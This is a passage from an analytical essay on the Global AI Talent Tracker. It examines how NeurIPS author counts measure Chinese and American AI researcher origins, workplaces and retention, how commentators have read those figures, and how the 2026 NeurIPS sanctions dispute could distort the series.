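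Visa barriers would also explain why the change shows up among newcomers and hardly at all among people who already had American careers. An attractive Chinese industry ought to draw both groups, though it could draw new graduates much more than established researchers, who would have to give up a job and perhaps uproot a family to move back.

There is little sign, though, that more Chinese researchers went to other countries instead, as we would expect if American visas were the main obstacle. About 7 percent of Chinese-origin researchers worked outside both China and the United States in 2019, between 5 and 9 percent in 2022 (depending on which edition's workplace shares one uses), and about 6 percent in 2025. The people who would once have gone to America mostly stayed in China, which suggests that China had become a better option, or at least better than Canada or Britain.

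The pandemic's effect is harder to judge. The United States barred most travelers from China in February 2020. China closed its own borders the next month and did not officially reopen them until 2023. Germany, France and India also kept more of their researchers by 2022, which fits a cause that affected every country. China's retention rose another 12 percentage points after travel resumed, but the pandemic may have contributed to that rise too, because students who began a doctorate in China in 2021 could still have been there in 2025.

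A fourth possibility is that growth in China's doctoral programs raised the retention rate, even if researchers wanted to leave as much as before. The Council of Economic Advisers found that the number of people earning AI-related degrees, including doctorates, was growing faster in China than in the United States. Doctoral students count as working where they study, so additional places at Chinese universities raise the retention rate immediately. Some of these students may go abroad after graduating, although few graduates of Chinese doctoral programs had done so by 2022.

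The retention rate also counts only people with papers accepted at NeurIPS, so it depends on how often researchers in each place get papers accepted. Suppose that 1,000 Chinese graduates split evenly between China and other countries. If 2 percent of those at home and 4 percent of those abroad have a paper accepted, there are 10 authors in China and 20 elsewhere, a retention rate of 33 percent. If the success rate at home then rises to 9 percent, there are 45 authors in China and still 20 elsewhere, so retention rises to 69 percent even though no one has moved. Chinese laboratories have clearly improved since 2019, which probably explains some of the measured rise.

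The tracker cannot separate these explanations because it records where people studied and worked, not the offers they had or the visas they failed to get. Sorting authors by the year they finished their first degree would help test the pandemic explanation. If travel restrictions kept people in China, those who graduated after the 2023 reopening should be leaving at closer to the old rate.

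## What can the figures support, and how have commentators used them?

Commentators have mostly used the tracker to argue that China is ahead in AI talent or that the United States depends on Chinese researchers. Both claims hold for authors at one conference, but many headlines make much broader claims.

### Is China ahead?

In March 2024 The New York Times reported the 47 percent figure in *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.*, which WRAL TechWire republished. The headline is right about where researchers took their first degree, though China already led on that measure in 2019. The Times also reported that the United States still hosted the largest share of researchers and that China lagged in generative AI, the technology used in chatbots. Damien Ma told the newspaper that many of China's new AI degree programs taught industrial applications rather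 than generative AI.

The 47 percent figure was still circulating in July 2026, on one of two charts that many Chinese internet users took as proof that their country's AI had surpassed America's. The economist Xi Chunying (2026) responded on the Chinese site Huxiu that 47 percent is the share of top researchers who were undergraduates in China, and that many of them went on to American doctorates and jobs at laboratories such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Only 28 percent of top researchers worked in China.

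The other chart showed where the first authors of NeurIPS papers worked in 2025. Xi accepted that China had become a leading center of AI research but not that it led in AI overall, which also depends on chips, computing power, capital and industry. The two charts shouldn't be compared directly, because one covers all authors in 2022 and the other covers only the first author of each paper in 2025.

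Readers also tend to take "Chinese origin" to mean Chinese by birth or citizenship. The ifeng article, which summarizes a Washington Post essay by Ma, gives Fei-Fei Li as an example of Chinese talent. Li grew up in Sichuan but went to college at Princeton, so the tracker would count her as American in origin. The tracker doesn't record citizenship, so its Chinese-origin researchers in the United States include people who have become American citizens and no longer need a visa. The ifeng headline adds that the strongest papers all come from China. The article's evidence is one paper, on the ResNet neural network, which Kaiming He and his co-authors wrote at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory.

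In September 2026 the claim changed from educating researchers to employing them. Stan wrote that China had overtaken the United States as the country where "the most elite AI researchers work", and The Information ran the headline "China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent". Carnegie's figures, 41 percent to 34, support this for NeurIPS authors. China's lead is less secure in The Economist's count, 37 percent to 32, which drew on 600 randomly chosen papers with almost 4,000 authors. The margin of error on that five-point gap is about 2.6 points if authors are independent, but 4 to 6 points if co-authors' workplaces are moderately to strongly correlated.

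Stan's phrase could suggest MacroPolo's smaller "most elite" group, but Carnegie's figures cover authors of accepted papers in general.

The News International reported that China "employed" 41 percent of leading researchers, but the tracker also counts graduate students. If students made up 47 percent of NeurIPS authors in China and 30 percent in the United States, in line with the data firm Digital Science's estimates for AI researchers in China and the West, the shares without students would be:

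China: 41 × 0.53 = 22 percent of all authors

United States: 34 × 0.70 = 24 percent of all authors

So the United States could still employ more of these researchers than China does. This estimate is rough because Digital Science's figures cover a much wider group than NeurIPS authors.

The Economist predicted that top researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continued. Extending the changes since 2022 in a straight line gives about that result, with 46 percent in China and 22 percent in America. But both changes have slowed. China's share rose by 17 points between 2019 and 2022 and, on The Economist's figures, by 9 in the next three years, while the fall in America's share slowed from 17 points to 10. If both changes keep slowing at these rates, the 2028 ratio will be closer to 1.6 to one.

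In the October 2026 article that The Straits Times republished, the Times argued that China struggles to recruit foreign researchers despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants. The 30 to 1 ratio is poor evidence for this, but other Carnegie figures support it. Researchers who took their first degree in China and stayed account for about 39 of the 41 percentage points in China's workplace share, so only about 3 percent of the researchers in China had studied elsewhere as undergraduates, compared with about two-thirds of those in the United States.

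### Does the United States depend on Chinese researchers?

In November 2025, Metz and Tan used the tracker to make the opposite point in a New York Times article, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. They cited the follow-up in which 87 of 100 researchers had stayed at US institutions, and noted that seven of the eleven researchers Meta first named as recruits to its Superintelligence Lab were born in China. Matt Sheehan told them that "the US AI industry is the biggest beneficiary of Chinese talent".

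The tracker supports the view that Chinese-origin researchers are a large part of American AI research. It is less clear whether their share is growing. Carnegie's data imply a rise from 38 to about 42 percent of researchers at US institutions between 2022 and 2025, but The Economist found roughly 35 percent in 2025, the same as the share with an American first degree. If Carnegie's sample includes too many people with Chinese degrees, the Chinese-origin share may not have risen since 2022.

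Sheehan and others use these figures to argue against driving Chinese researchers away, because they think the benefits of employing them far outweigh the risk of espionage. The tracker has no data on espionage, so it can inform only one side of that comparison. It also doesn't show how much American research would suffer if these researchers left, which depends on how good their replacements would be. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Metz and Tan that a wider crackdown was "a real threat to US companies' edge in AI". The tracker shows the size of the group at risk, but the consequences she describes are her own expert judgment.

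According to the ifeng summary, Ma's Washington Post essay called more specifically for the United States to revoke the 2020 proclamation restricting Chinese graduate students. The tracker can't separate the effect of visa rules from that of China's AI boom, so its figures are better evidence that the United States has talent to lose than that the proclamation is causing the loss.

A country-by-country count also hides a lot of joint work. Metz and Tan cite a study by alphaXiv, a company that tracks AI research, which found that American and Chinese researchers had collaborated more often since 2018 than those of any other two countries. Microsoft alone co-wrote at least 92 important papers with Chinese organizations. The tracker assigns each author to one country, so a paper with authors in Seattle and Beijing adds to both countries' totals.

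### Do NeurIPS authors represent the people who build the strongest models?

The main objection to all these uses, which The Economist raises alongside its own count, is that the people who publish at NeurIPS may not be those who matter most to frontier AI. Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and the Chinese practice of releasing models openly may also encourage developers to publish. America's leading researchers, by contrast, increasingly work at secretive frontier laboratories. Google presented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, at NeurIPS in 2017, but a company with a comparable advance today has stronger commercial reasons to keep it private.

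All three tendencies make China's share of authors larger than its share of equally capable researchers. The size of the effect is unknown, but the relationship is simple:

ratio of authors = ratio of researchers × ratio of publishing rates

In 2025 there were 41 authors in China for every 34 in the United States, a ratio of 1.2. If a researcher in China was 20 percent more likely to have a NeurIPS paper than an equally capable one in the United States, the two countries had about the same number of researchers of that ability. A difference of that size is quite plausible given the incentives, so the figures can't show which country has more top researchers.

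In the Carnegie Endowment study, Ma and Yang defend their choice of NeurIPS. They argue that using the same conference every time allows like-for-like comparisons and that the researchers who publish there are the people most likely to advance the technology. They also say theirs is the only continuous study of elite AI talent over the past six years.

The first argument works if the bias stays the same. If researchers in China had always been twice as likely to publish, China's share would be too high in every edition, but the ratio between the countries would still rise and fall with the true ratio. The argument fails if willingness to publish changes in only one country. When an American researcher moves from a university to a laboratory that publishes nothing, they disappear from the sample, and the American workplace share falls although nobody has left the country. The second argument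 assumes what critics dispute.

The ratio of authors in China to authors in the United States rose from 0.19 in 2019 to 0.59 in 2022 and 1.2 in 2025. To explain the whole increase since 2019, publishing habits would have had to shift more than sixfold, which is not believable. A twofold shift would be enough to explain the increase since 2022.

If the whole shift came from reduced publishing in the United States, half of the researchers who would have published there must have stopped. Of the 87 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang found still at US institutions, 41 worked for companies, so a drop of that size would require nearly all company researchers to stop publishing. Secrecy therefore probably explains some of China's gain since 2022 but not all of it. Google's fall from first place in the institutional ranking fits either explanation, since Google may be publishing less or Chinese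 universities may have grown faster.

An accepted paper is also now doubtful evidence that the researchers named on it are elite. *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, published in The Transmitter, reports an analysis that found many papers accepted in 2025 cited works that do not exist, a sign of careless use of generative AI.

### Counts that do not depend on NeurIPS

One way around the problem is to count people in other ways. The results for Chinese-educated people in the United States differ enormously:

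| Group | Who counts as Chinese-educated | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 authors at US institutions (Carnegie) | First degree from China | about 42% |
| NeurIPS 2025 authors at US institutions (The Economist) | First degree from China | about 35% |
| 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 | Any degree from China | 15% |
| US AI workforce, September 2025 (Interface) | First university education in China | 7.7% |

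The Economist's GPT-5 count comes closest to measuring the people who build a frontier model, but OpenAI's list of contributors includes marketing, design and leadership staff. About 72 of the 483 people listed, or 15 percent, were educated in China. Even if all 72 were researchers, the Chinese-educated share of OpenAI's researchers would be below the 35 percent among American NeurIPS authors if the list included more than about 207 researchers, or 43 percent of the names. At Meta, a leaked list described half of the Superintelligence Lab as being from China. The two laboratories differ so much that neither is a good guide to the industry.

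*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the European technology policy think tank Interface, covers a far larger group. It identifies 1.6 million people in technical AI work from public professional profiles collected by the data company Revelio Labs. Most are not researchers in the tracker's sense. The group includes software developers, data scientists and people in neighboring fields who have an interest in AI. Interface used a language model to sort the profiles into tiers, and the model sorted 80 percent of a 100-profile test set correctly.

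Interface found that the Chinese-trained share of the American AI workforce fell from 10.6 percent in April 2024 to 7.7 percent in September 2025. The share also fell in France and Singapore, and Interface suggests that more people are returning to China. But the dataset doesn't cover China properly, so it can't show whether they are.

The fall is also suspiciously fast. If the American workforce stayed the same size, 27 percent of its Chinese-trained members would have had to leave within seventeen months. By comparison, only 10 of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers moved to Chinese institutions in six years. Growth in other groups explains part of the difference (the Indian-trained share rose from 15.6 to 19 percent), and changes in who keeps a public profile may explain more. Interface's result is compatible with Carnegie's, because the Chinese-trained share could fall among ordinary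 developers while rising among researchers.

The best alternative evidence on China concerns DeepSeek. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI traced the careers of more than 200 of the company's researchers and found that more than half had never left China to study. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree. This is a single company, but it shows that people who stayed in China can build models close to the frontier, which a count of conference papers cannot establish.

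The balance of AI talent between China and the United States depends on how selective the count is, and China's position is stronger when the group is wider. Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of 3.6 to 1, according to the ifeng article. The ratio is 1.2 to 1 among NeurIPS authors, and the United States was far ahead among oral-paper authors in 2022.

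### The other "Version 3.0"

Readers looking for the latest edition may find a set of figures that isn't part of the series. When MacroPolo closed, it posted a notice at archivemacropolo.org that the site was an archive and would carry no new work. In 2026 the same address carried a page titled *The Global AI Talent Tracker* and labeled "Version 3.0". Ma and Yang call their study "AI Talent v3.0", so the two are easy to confuse.

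The figures on the archive page are incompatible with the real series. The page gives China's retention rate as 11 percent, down from 16 percent in 2019, but MacroPolo's figure for 2019 was 34 percent and Carnegie's for 2025 is 69 percent. It gives the Chinese-origin share as 38 percent, below the 47 percent MacroPolo had already reported for 2022. Someone relying on this page would conclude that China is losing its researchers faster than before, when the published editions show the opposite.

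The page's account of its method is also inconsistent. The data is labeled NeurIPS 2025, but the list of sources stops at NeurIPS 2024. The method is supposed to cover every author of the 9,087 papers accepted at three conferences, yet the total is only 4,622 researchers, or about one for every two papers. A companion page, *AI Research Talent Data*, gives the same total but attributes it to NeurIPS 2024 alone. None of these numbers is reliable enough to compare with the 2020, 2023 or 2026 editions.

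### The 2026 sanctions dispute

In 2026 a dispute between NeurIPS and Chinese scientific bodies threatened the series. On March 23 the foundation that runs the conference published a handbook that tied submissions to US sanctions rules, according to Caixin Global (2026). The handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool that covered more restrictions than the conference had to follow. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported that the policy effectively barred companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

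Two days later the China Computer Federation, a professional body, called on Chinese researchers not to submit or review papers. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reported that the Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal. On March 27 the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science professionals, stopped funding travel to NeurIPS 2026. CAST's *Statement* (2026) added that papers accepted there would no longer count as "representative achievements" in applications for its project funding. That threat only makes sense if such papers had helped applicants before, so it also supports The Economist's point about incentives.

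NeurIPS apologized the same day. The organizers blamed a miscommunication with their legal team, replaced the link with a list of sanctioned people and companies, and said the policy was the same as in previous years.

A boycott would break the series because the tracker has no way to distinguish researchers who leave a country from researchers who stop submitting. Suppose half of the authors in China had stayed away from NeurIPS 2025 and nobody had moved:

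| | Carnegie's 2025 figure | With half of China's authors absent |
|---|---|---|
| China's workplace share | 41% | 26% |
| American workplace share | 34% | 43% |
| China's origin share | 57% | 47% |
| China's retention rate | 69% | 53% |

Journalists would then report that America had retaken the lead and that Chinese researchers were leaving home again. Even a much smaller boycott, by about one in six of China's authors, would eliminate the country's lead.

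There is some reason to doubt that many researchers joined the boycott. The China Computer Federation had earlier downgraded another conference, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, but Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that Chinese researchers did not submit fewer papers as a result. Visa problems kept many of them from attending, but that alone wouldn't affect the tracker, which counts accepted papers rather than attendance. However, a call to boycott is stronger than a downgrade, and CAST attached a financial penalty to it.

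The next NeurIPS conference opens in Sydney on December 6, 2026, according to NeurIPS (2026). If China's share of its authors is lower than in 2025, researchers could check for a boycott by seeing whether the share also fell at other leading AI conferences. A fall at NeurIPS alone would suggest that Chinese researchers had sent their papers elsewhere.
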